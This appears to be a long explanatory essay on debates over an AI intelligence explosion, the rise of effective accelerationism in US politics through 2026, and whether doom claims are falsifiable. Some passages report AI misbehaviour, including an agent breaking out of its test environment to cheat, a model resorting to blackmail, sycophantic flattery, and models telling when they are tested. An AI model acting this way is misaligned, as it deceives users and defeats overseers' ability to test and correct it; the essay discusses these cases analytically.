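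Much of their disagreement therefore concerns how quickly rivals can catch up. Suppose the leading project doubles its ability every week, and its rivals can copy each improvement after three weeks. The leader is then never more than eight times ahead. If copying takes ten weeks, the leader gets about a thousand times ahead. Hanson's observation that ideas leak is well supported, but leaks keep rivals close only if they are fast compared with the progress. A lead of a few months, which rarely matters much in an ordinary industry, could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

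Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. According to LessWrong's overview, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they held a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013, and Hanson wrote about it again in 2014. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Scopes Trial, the famous American court case about teaching evolution. The essay also notes that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which now looks less likely. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI in the 2010s became general earlier and faster than he had argued it would.

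Since 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has been the leading defender of the view that AI progress will be gradual. He rejects the idea of a sudden takeoff but still thinks AI could be catastrophic.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, had been the Singularity Institute's director of research. In October 2010 he published a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, attacking the institute's main belief. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving the design safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could be dangerous, but thought the institute had never shown that disaster was so likely.

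He complained that he could find no careful statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it from conversations and scattered posts. As he understood it, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Human values are also so complicated that an AI with nearly the right ones might still do terrible things, and a sudden takeoff would leave no time to correct it.

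Goertzel answered that engineers would design an AGI deliberately rather than pick a mind at random, and that they could raise it among people and teach it as they would a child. He also doubted that human values are so fragile, since they have changed greatly over the centuries without collapsing. He wanted researchers to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, and study their ethics, because he thought a theory of safety would be more useful if it came from experience with real machines.

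Goertzel's point about random minds is correct but doesn't remove the danger, because people who aim can still miss, as darts players do. The risk depends on how large the target is and how well engineers can aim, and neither he nor the institute could measure that in 2010. His advice to study real systems has since become normal practice. AI companies now test each model for deception and other dangerous behaviour, though this doesn't solve the problem that the first attempt has to work.

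The complaint that no one had set out the argument in full had more effect. Hanson had made it to Yudkowsky in 1998, and a former insider was still making it in 2010. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the case at length in 2014. Goertzel read it and remained unconvinced, but critics now had a fixed text to respond to.

### "Cult" and the call for better critics

Outside these circles, most people who had heard of the singularity associated it with Kurzweil. In June 2010 The New York Times ran a long article about him and his followers. The science journalist John Horgan responded in Scientific American with a column titled *Singularity Schtick*, in which he wrote of a "Singularity cult" and wondered whether Kurzweil believed what he said or was "just spouting it" to sell books, courses and health supplements. The same year John Rennie, a former editor of the magazine, accused Kurzweil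 of making predictions too slippery to check.

Horgan also objected on scientific grounds. Kurzweil had written that the brain is far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding new layers of complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the genome, few of the promised medical benefits had appeared, and the search for Alzheimer's treatments had mostly failed.

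Singularity Hub, a news site friendly to the idea, complained in 2010 that the field needed better critics. Horgan's column partly deserved that complaint. His evidence about the brain was relevant, but whether Kurzweil sold vitamins had no bearing on whether the brain could be copied. Horgan also admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed he was talking to a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improving machines doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves or dates.

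In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT's Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough without software as capable as the mind, and that writing such software would probably require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They said a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the more closely scientists examine a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

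Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He said that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only his 2001 essay, and hadn't engaged with the book's arguments. He still answered their main points. He argued that software had improved too, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better methods for a factor of about 43,000. He also repeated that the genome is too small to describe a separate design for every part of the brain.

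The arithmetic supports him on that last point. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, and by Kurzweil's own estimate the brain has 100 trillion connections, or 250,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify each connection, so the brain must grow from patterns that repeat many times, and experience must shape much of the remaining detail. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, and people have studied the game for centuries. Horgan's evidence about the genome supports this too, because scientists could read the genome long before they could explain what most of it does.

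Neither article predicted that engineers would later teach machines to write and program by training large networks on text, without first working out how the brain does it. This method avoided the obstacle that Allen and Greaves considered most serious, and it did not need the brain scans from which Kurzweil had expected to get the software.

### Judging an idea by its believers

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk in Zagreb called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. The transcript spread widely online. Part of it answers Bostrom directly. Cegłowski argued, for example, that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, since even Einstein would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. (The cat usually does end up at the vet, though, which is closer to what safety advocates fear.)

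In the rest of the talk, Cegłowski discussed the people who believe in superintelligence. He asked his audience to imagine strangers in robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO will land in two years. He said a sensible person would send them away because of the robes, even if they could answer every objection. He thought believers in superintelligence showed similar warning signs. They tended to be grandiose, they hoped to live forever, and they imagined that a few clever programmers would decide the fate of the universe. He also thought the belief was bad for them, because it made other people's present problems seem unimportant.

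Judging ideas by how odd their supporters seem is reasonable for someone who can't check the arguments, since nobody has time to refute every inventor of a perpetual-motion machine. But odd people also hold true beliefs. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and interpreting biblical prophecies, and someone who judged him by those interests would have rejected his laws of motion too.

Judging the idea by its believers also gives different results at different times. In 1998 they were mostly futurists on an email list. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, were warning of extinction too. Anyone who treated believers' robes as evidence against the idea in 2016 should have treated that award as evidence for it. Horgan had already rejected this kind of evidence in 2010, when he wrote that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics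 and Buddhists, but that their faith made resurrection and reincarnation no more credible. By the same reasoning, having strange believers doesn't make an idea false.

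## How the dispute over acceleration reached politics, 2022 to 2026

In 2016 few politicians had an opinion about superintelligence. In September 2026 the American president and six companies signed an accord on what his government now calls "Super Intelligence". In between, effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew from a Twitter joke into the name for one side of a national argument, and its supporters got much of what they wanted from Washington. That alone doesn't show that they caused it, because the government may have had other reasons to act. Better evidence would be officials who acted on the movement's arguments, supporters in key jobs, or a policy that nobody else had a reason to want.

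### A joke and two open letters

Verdon has admitted that his May 2022 announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to the early days of the Covid pandemic. Verdon, then working at a large tech company, began joining late-night Twitter voice chats with other frustrated engineers, who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. He and Bayeslord published their list of principles on July 10, 2022.

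Few people outside those circles had reason to care until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

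No major laboratory paused, but e/acc now had something to oppose. Asparouhova finds it unusual for technologists to ask for limits on their own work before it has done demonstrable harm. Programmers, for example, campaigned for the right to share encryption software when the US government classed it as a munition and restricted its export.

The founders' serious replies were milder than their slogans. Bayeslord wrote that they considered "reliability engineering" valuable and wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In a public voice chat in March 2023, the musician Grimes told the founders, "You are freaking people out", and warned that they would drive non-profits to campaign for regulation. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order gave accelerationists a national policy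 to oppose, though nothing suggests that e/acc provoked it.

Marc Andreessen published his manifesto the same month and named Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". The e/acc label he took up was already more than a year old, although *P(doom)*, a student newspaper article (Mathur, 2026), credits him and Verdon with launching e/acc.

### What drew technologists to the label

Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles didn't work on AI. Asparouhova attributes the label's appeal to public anger at tech companies after the 2016 American election. Engineers who had thought they were improving the world had to defend their employers to friends and family. Verdon said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

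She borrows the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between indefinite optimists, who expect the future to be better without knowing how, and definite optimists, who have a plan and work on it. In the 2010s many founders were indefinite optimists who copied a successful app into one industry after another. Later founders turned to nuclear energy, aerospace and biotechnology. E/acc had no plan itself but praised people who had one. Verdon quit his job, sold his car, moved in with his parents and bought $100,000 worth of AI chips to start a company.

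The writer Molly White gives a less flattering explanation in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*: Silicon Valley's philosophies, including effective altruism, tend to approve of whatever makes their followers rich. In Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls e/acc a "balm" for highly paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs.

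These explanations fit different people. An engineer who gives up a salary and borrows money to start a company isn't protecting a fortune, but an investor with shares in AI start-ups gains if the government leaves those companies alone. White's explanation is more useful for understanding the politics, because investors could pay for campaigns, while most engineers could only post online.

### The OpenAI crisis and the unmasking of Verdon

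On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Some directors had ties to effective altruism, and many e/acc supporters assumed they wanted to stop AI. Within hours one entrepreneur called the firing the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Verdon wrote, "No one will trust doomers ever again."

A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that the risk of extinction had played little part. The directors mainly feared that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. He returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which gave the board a strong reason to back down. The movement had misread the dispute, and the posts about doomers probably didn't affect the outcome. Torres nevertheless observed, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, that Altman's return gave the movement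 "a burst of momentum".

The same month, hundreds of people went to a San Francisco club night called "Keep AI Open", which Verdon's company Extropic co-sponsored. DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes the event as a coming-out party for e/acc, with a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Grimes played the music, although she said she deeply disagreed with the movement.

On December 1 Forbes revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. A university forensics centre had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes argued that naming him was in the public interest. Verdon had ordinary reasons for staying anonymous, but by then he was raising money for a company that would sell AI hardware, and readers of his case for building AI faster could fairly want to know that.

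Politicians had started to notice too. That December Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", meaning effective accelerationism. "You can't break things when you are talking about AI," she said.

Verdon began to argue in public under his own name. In early 2024 the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* hosted a debate between him and Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. The podcast billed it as a showdown between e/acc's leader and a "doomer". Leahy pressed Verdon on how society should control dangerous technology, and Verdon warned against over-regulation and central control.

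Ideology critics disliked seeing the dispute presented as a contest between two sides. Torres told Dodds that the two movements were having "a family dispute" that left out biased algorithms and the environment, and White wrote that the argument over AI had far more than two sides. They had a point about the legislation that followed, since many of the people who shaped it belonged to neither camp.

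### State laws and the president's advisers

The first big legislative fight was in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Andreessen's firm, Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi campaigned against it. Pelosi had a reason to oppose the bill that didn't depend on e/acc, since it might hurt her state's largest industry. Musk, whom many accelerationists admired, supported it.

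The fight then moved between Sacramento and Washington, and neither side won consistently:

| Date | Decision | Side it favoured | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Accelerationists | A law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security |
| January 2025 | President Trump cancels Biden's AI order | Accelerationists | The Republican platform had promised it, saying the order held back innovation |
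| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Supporters of regulation | Opponents of the ban wanted states to be able to protect children and artists |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Supporters of regulation | California could protect the public while its AI industry kept growing |
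| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Accelerationists | Fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down |

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. They complained about Biden's AI policy, as well as his treatment of cryptocurrency companies and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains. After the election, Trump chose David Sacks, another investor, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says that investors such as Andreessen and Sacks have "considerable sway in the White House", although Sacks had left the post by then.

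This is good evidence that accelerationist investors influenced policy, but much weaker evidence that e/acc did. Andreessen took phrases from the movement, but he had been praising software companies and urging people to build long before Verdon's first post, and his firm would profit from light regulation whether or not e/acc's claims about the will of the universe were true. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *what are some good critiques of e acc effective* made a similar distinction, saying that e/acc supporters "haven't achieved much concretely", although their arguments resembled those of influential people such as Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

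A few officials did have a direct link to e/acc. Asparouhova lists Jim O'Neill, a science investor, among the tech figures whose attention it had caught. He later became Trump's deputy health secretary, a job that gave him little say over AI regulation.

Campaign money can win votes for AI growth from politicians who have never heard of e/acc. According to eNCA, Andreessen and his allies "lavishly fund" political action committees, which give to Republicans and Democrats who favour AI growth. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic has led an effort to match that spending on the other side.

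In 2024, Hendrycks told Dodds that competition between companies explains the main events in AI, and that "other ideologies, don't really matter that much". Competition does explain why the companies kept building through every change in the political argument. But Hendrycks's claim goes a little too far, since competition can't explain why Newsom vetoed one safety bill and signed another a year later.

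### "The AI Doc"

Verdon and Leahy appeared on opposite sides again in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asked his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Many of the safety advocates said no, while the optimists said there had never been a better time.

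In the film, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Movie Review*, Leahy and others explain why making something smarter than people is dangerous. Roher panics and looks for reassurance, and Verdon and other optimists tell him that the future will be awesome and that people have always feared new technology. Then critics including Timnit Gebru raise concerns about faked videos, inequality and corporate power. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave interviews, while Mark Zuckerberg declined and Musk agreed but then got too busy. The film ends by urging viewers to call their representatives in Congress and support an international treaty.

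Verdon called the film pretty balanced, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI recommended it highly. Mowshowitz thinks it pleased both sides because safety advocates wanted to make their argument and the optimists wanted to be cheerful, and both got to. He adds that the optimists gave no real reason to think superintelligence would be safe. Mowshowitz is a safety advocate, but Robin Hanson, who isn't, also said that better arguments existed and nobody in the film made them.

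The film earned $1.3 million at the box office, or roughly 100,000 tickets. It may have reached some influential people, but an audience that small can't have moved public opinion much by itself.

### The White House accord

On September 16, 2026, an X account linked to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, posted a picture of Trump with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur takes this as a sign of how far the dispute had spread. The government had adopted e/acc's hostility to effective altruism, though not e/acc itself. Effective altruism had also made enemies for other reasons, above all its donor Sam Bankman-Fried, who stole billions of dollars from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange.

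Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the companies signed their accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia among the executives who met him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the government for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

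Accelerationists could welcome the first two parts of that summary. The audits were closer to what their opponents had wanted, since the 2023 pause letter had also called for auditing. But that resemblance doesn't prove that the letter influenced the accord, nor does the accord's optimism prove that Verdon did. The six companies were present at the negotiations and had their own reasons to prefer promises to laws.

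By December 2026, several company leaders had publicly supported some kind of slowdown. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and Altman was saying that governments must limit how fast AI may improve itself. Accelerationists suspect such leaders of wanting rules that would crush smaller rivals. Safety advocates complain that the leaders ask for a slower pace but keep racing. One test of their sincerity is whether they support rules that bind the largest companies and exempt small ones, because a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would gain little from such rules.

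### The statement against Anthropic

In November people from both sides joined in opposing Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Verdon and Leahy both signed it. Other signatories included Nate Soares, Émile Torres, and the sceptics Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes a statement by Hendrycks that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

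The wording made this possible because signatories did not have to say whether AI development should speed up or slow down. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. The sentence only attributes the warning to Anthropic, so both someone like Soares, who believes it, and Verdon, who need not, can sign. The signatories also accuse the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and trying to "amass power", which fits Verdon's fear of one company getting far ahead of the rest.

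The organisers' more specific charges come mostly from the AI safety side. According to Constantin, they object that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. They also say it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which is an odd complaint for an accelerationist to endorse.

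The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### What became of the movement

E/acc never had much of an organisation. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and hoped to find allies in it, told Dodds in early 2024 that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations. There were some gatherings, including one with about 65 people, but e/acc existed mostly as posts and memes.

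Little evidence supports reports that even the gatherings have stopped. In June 2026 Katja Grace's *what is up with e acc* asked whether the movement really existed. One person replied that it was "a brief meme, which died", citing the end of the large meetups in London, but added that smaller ones continued under other names. Meetup's undated *eacc sf* page advertises monthly events in San Francisco. Verdon and Vitalik Buterin compared e/acc with d/acc in that city in March 2026, and Frontier Tower SF's event listing, *e/acc & d/acc*, shows that their conversation filled up. Verdon was still defending the movement on Manifold in July.

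The e/acc label seems to be less fashionable now. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, compared the tech world's ideologies to fast fashion, with e/acc replacing effective altruism for a season. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, puts the movement's peak in the summer of 2024. It argues that believing in AI set people apart only until everyone agreed that AI mattered. By then students feared for their jobs, and programmers who had welcomed AI worried that anyone could copy their products.

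A comment on that post offers another explanation, that e/acc tied itself to Trump's movement and faded because it had won the unregulated tech sector it wanted. In an informal Twitter poll early in the movement, supporters split about evenly between left and right, so the tie to Trump came later. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues almost the opposite, that accelerationists backed Trump and got a president who slowed technology down. The record on AI law partly supports both claims. Trump removed federal rules and attacked state ones, but California kept its safety law, and in December 2026 his government gave the six companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

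## Whether the claims can be proved wrong

Accelerationists, sceptics and ideology critics have all accused someone of making claims that no evidence could refute. The accusation fits some of the main claims in the dispute much better than others.

| Claim | What it rules out | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | No machine or enhanced person clearly surpasses human intelligence | End of 2030 |
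| Kurzweil: AI reaches human level by 2029 | People still do some intellectual work that no AI can do | End of 2029 |
| Kurzweil: merging with machines multiplies human intelligence a millionfold by 2045 | People still think with unaided brains | End of 2045 |
| There will be an intelligence explosion | AI takes over AI research, and progress doesn't speed up | No date, unless the forecaster adds one |
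| Growth follows the "will of the universe" | Nothing | Never |
| A superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone | Someone builds one and people survive | No date, and only after it exists |

Vinge and Kurzweil took the greatest risk of being wrong, because they named dates. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is especially strict. He predicts that AI will be able to do everything any human can do, so a single intellectual task that only people can do at the end of that year would contradict him. His forecast of a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045 is vaguer, because nobody has a unit for measuring it. If a few people had useful brain implants by then, both sides could claim to be right.

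A prediction of an intelligence explosion can't be proved wrong if it gives no date, because the explosion could always come later. For the same reason, the claim that machines will never surpass humans can't be confirmed, though it would be easy to refute if they did.

Verdon and Bayeslord's appeal to the "will of the universe" can't be proved wrong, because any outcome could be what the universe willed. They could replace it with a definite claim, such as that matter supplied with energy always comes to capture more of it. But England's example of a wine glass contradicts that claim, because the glass shatters instead of capturing more energy.

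Yudkowsky and Soares make a falsifiable claim, but the only direct test is to build a superintelligence. The claim that a wild mushroom is deadly is also falsifiable, but sensible people check it through indirect evidence, such as the colour of the spores, rather than by eating the mushroom. Safety advocates and their critics disagree about whether today's AI provides any indirect evidence about superintelligence.

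### Should people stop talking about a singularity?

A philosopher argued in the journal Philosophy and Technology in 2023 that people should abandon the concept of a technological singularity. According to the argument, the word has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning, and all three options are unattractive.

A singularity, in the literal sense, is a point where some quantity becomes infinite. A simple formula for water going down a plughole gives its speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre. Water at the exact centre would therefore move infinitely fast, which real water never does. The philosopher concludes that a literal singularity is a quirk of the mathematics and will probably never occur in nature.

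*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes one such singularity, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted in 1960 by fitting a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

The philosopher is right that nobody should expect infinite intelligence. But the plughole formula correctly predicts that water speeds up as it approaches the centre, and the singularitarian argument requires only that acceleration. Chalmers makes the same point about intelligence. The philosopher replies that Chalmers can't have it both ways and must rely on a metaphor.

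As a metaphor, "singularity" means a drastic change in civilisation within decades. One philosopher objects that the evidence for such a change is a set of rising curves, which fit growth that later levels off just as well. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for ever, and another starts the same way but cannot exceed a million. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 1,023, so someone who saw only those years could not tell them apart. After twenty years they stand at about 1,049,000 and 512,000.

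This is a good objection to extending a trend line. But it counts equally against the philosopher's view that technology will soon level off, which relies on a supposed natural law that all growth follows an S-curve. Even if there is such a law, it doesn't determine the level at which growth stops. The speed of passenger jets, for example, levelled off decades ago, far above the speed of any bird. Good's and Chalmers's arguments don't depend on the trend line, because they are based on machines that design better machines.

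If the word "singularity" has no meaning, neither does the claim that a singularity is coming, and the philosopher calls that claim pseudoscience. But "AI will outdo the best people at virtually every intellectual task by 2045" makes sense without the word, and the philosopher accepts that superhuman machines might arrive even if everyone stopped talking about a singularity. The trilemma is therefore a good reason to state forecasts in plainer terms, especially when Altman speaks of being "in the singularity" in July and "on the eve" of it in December, but it isn't a reason to reject the forecasts.

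### "What would falsify the hypothesis?"

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen accused safety advocates of making claims that can't be proved wrong. "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" he asked. He also asked how anyone could tell that AI was entering a danger zone, and complained that the main reply was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

The question about a danger zone is the most useful of the three, because safety advocates can answer it with a list of abilities to watch for, such as an AI's ability to deceive testers or copy itself to other computers. But Andreessen doesn't hold his own view to the same standard. He calls it a "category error" to think that AI could decide to kill people, because it isn't alive and so doesn't want anything. If that is true by definition, nothing an AI does could count against it, not even what the OpenAI agent did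 when it broke out of its test environment to cheat.

The founders of Mechanize made a more careful case in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, rather than asking them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory that predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives "functionally unfalsifiable".

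In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update. They argue that AI would behave this way if it had alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are distinctly human, and that most chatbots rarely do such things.

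Yudkowsky and Soares give much less weight to good behaviour, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, they argue, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

The analogy is persuasive because people have often eaten cookies that colleagues brought to the office and have rarely heard of a poisoning. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. A closer comparison might be a new employee who is polite throughout a trial period. Most polite employees are decent, but a dishonest one would be polite too, so the manager learns little from the politeness.

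Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution can change only genes, which contain far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts every number in an AI's network. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

On the forum LessWrong, a user who signs as S.K. answered the essay line by line. S.K. pointed to AI behaviour that is less human, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models shared. S.K. argued that even if AIs had human drives, this would be little comfort, since the Germans who supported the Nazis had them too. S.K. added that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so none has a reason to try.

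If that last argument holds, the charge is partly right. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, researchers can't use good behaviour before then to tell whether an AI is dangerous. They can try to get round this by giving a model a fake chance to escape, but S.K. thinks today's models can probably tell when someone is testing them.

The essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, in January 2026, where readers raised other objections:

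- One wrote that a logical argument doesn't need data. This is true of the logic, but the premises about how training works are claims about the world, and those do need evidence.
- Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That may be a stronger argument, but it is no longer the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.
- A third replied that engineers don't set an AI's numbers one by one. They choose a way of scoring its answers and a rule for updating the numbers, and both would easily fit into DNA. Training may therefore give them less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

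Another comment denied that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting the faults of modern AI. In 1998, before he founded his institute, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The example weakens Yudkowsky's claim to special insight, but it supports his view that trainers don't always get the behaviour they want.

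Two readers tried to arrange a bet on the end of the world. Because nobody could collect afterwards, they proposed that the sceptic pay first and the believer pay back more later if life went on as normal. The sceptic estimated that $1,000 in the stock market would grow to about $1,920 by 2035. Allowing for a one-in-four chance that the believer wouldn't pay, the sceptic would need about $2,560 back to break even. Such a bet shows how strongly people hold their beliefs, but an uneventful 2035 would refute only those who had expected disaster by then.

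### Evidence that separates two theories

Some LessWrong users answer the charge of unfalsifiability by arguing that evidence can separate two theories only where their predictions differ. If safety advocates and Mechanize both expect chatbots to stay mostly friendly until AI is far more powerful, a friendly chatbot refutes neither side's theory. Anyone who calls the other side's theory unfalsifiable on those grounds has to say the same of their own.

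Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, makes this exact. To compare theory A with theory B after some event:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if A is true) / (chance of the event if B is true)

| Chance according to A | Chance according to B | If the event happens, the odds on A | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | stay the same | stay the same |
| 90% | 80% | rise 1.125 times | halve |
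| 90% | 10% | rise ninefold | fall to a ninth |

If someone thinks theories A and B are equally likely, seeing an event that had a 90% chance under A and an 80% chance under B would raise their confidence in A only to 53%. If the event had a 10% chance under B instead, their confidence in A would rise to 90%.

The formula also clarifies the argument about cookies. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model to misbehave in 5% of tests and Mechanize expects 1%. One bad result multiplies the odds on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory by five, while one good result lowers them by about 4%. They can therefore give much more weight to bad behaviour than to good behaviour. But they can't ignore good behaviour, because each good result counts slightly against their theory and there are a great many good results.

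Whether a prediction counts as risky also depends on which rival view it is compared with. Yudkowsky disagreed sharply with people who thought that general AI was impossible or centuries away, and progress since then is evidence for his view over theirs. It isn't evidence for his view over that of the founders of Mechanize, who also expect machines to do everyone's work.

This symmetry doesn't justify extreme confidence. Yudkowsky once put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5%. To get there from even odds, someone needs evidence that favours disaster by 199 to 1. If the theory predicts nothing distinctive before the disaster, observations can't supply that evidence, and the confidence has to come from the argument alone. Some of his opponents have the same problem. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues, one reader put the chance of a single person or AI dominating everyone else within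 ten years at less than 0.001%, and called the figure "just a guess". Getting there from even odds would take evidence of about 100,000 to 1 against it.

### Tests for a singularity

Singularitarians can answer the charge by saying in advance what would count against them. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test of the feedback exponent, k in the earlier equation. Researchers would repeatedly measure AI's ability and how fast it was rising, then estimate k. They would report runaway growth only if the estimate was above 1 by more than the margin of error. An estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.1 would pass at the usual 5% level, but with a standard error of 0.3 it would not.

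Accelerating growth is easy to mistake for the approach to a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord imagines that some measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Even if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month forever, the measure would still be finite on every date.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus instead looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He reasons that growth can speed up without limit if machines replace workers easily enough. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper compared with wages. If companies respond by using 14% more machines per worker, they spend a growing share of their money on machines, and the economy depends less and less on slow-growing human labour. If they use only 9% more, that share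 shrinks, and labour limits growth.

Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, and the dividing line is 1. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, machines improve by 10% a year, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. He defines a singularity as the time when the economy starts to grow by more than 20% a year, fast enough to double in under four years.

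A working-paper version applied six tests, mostly to American data from before 2016:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Unclear, because it is too close to 1 |
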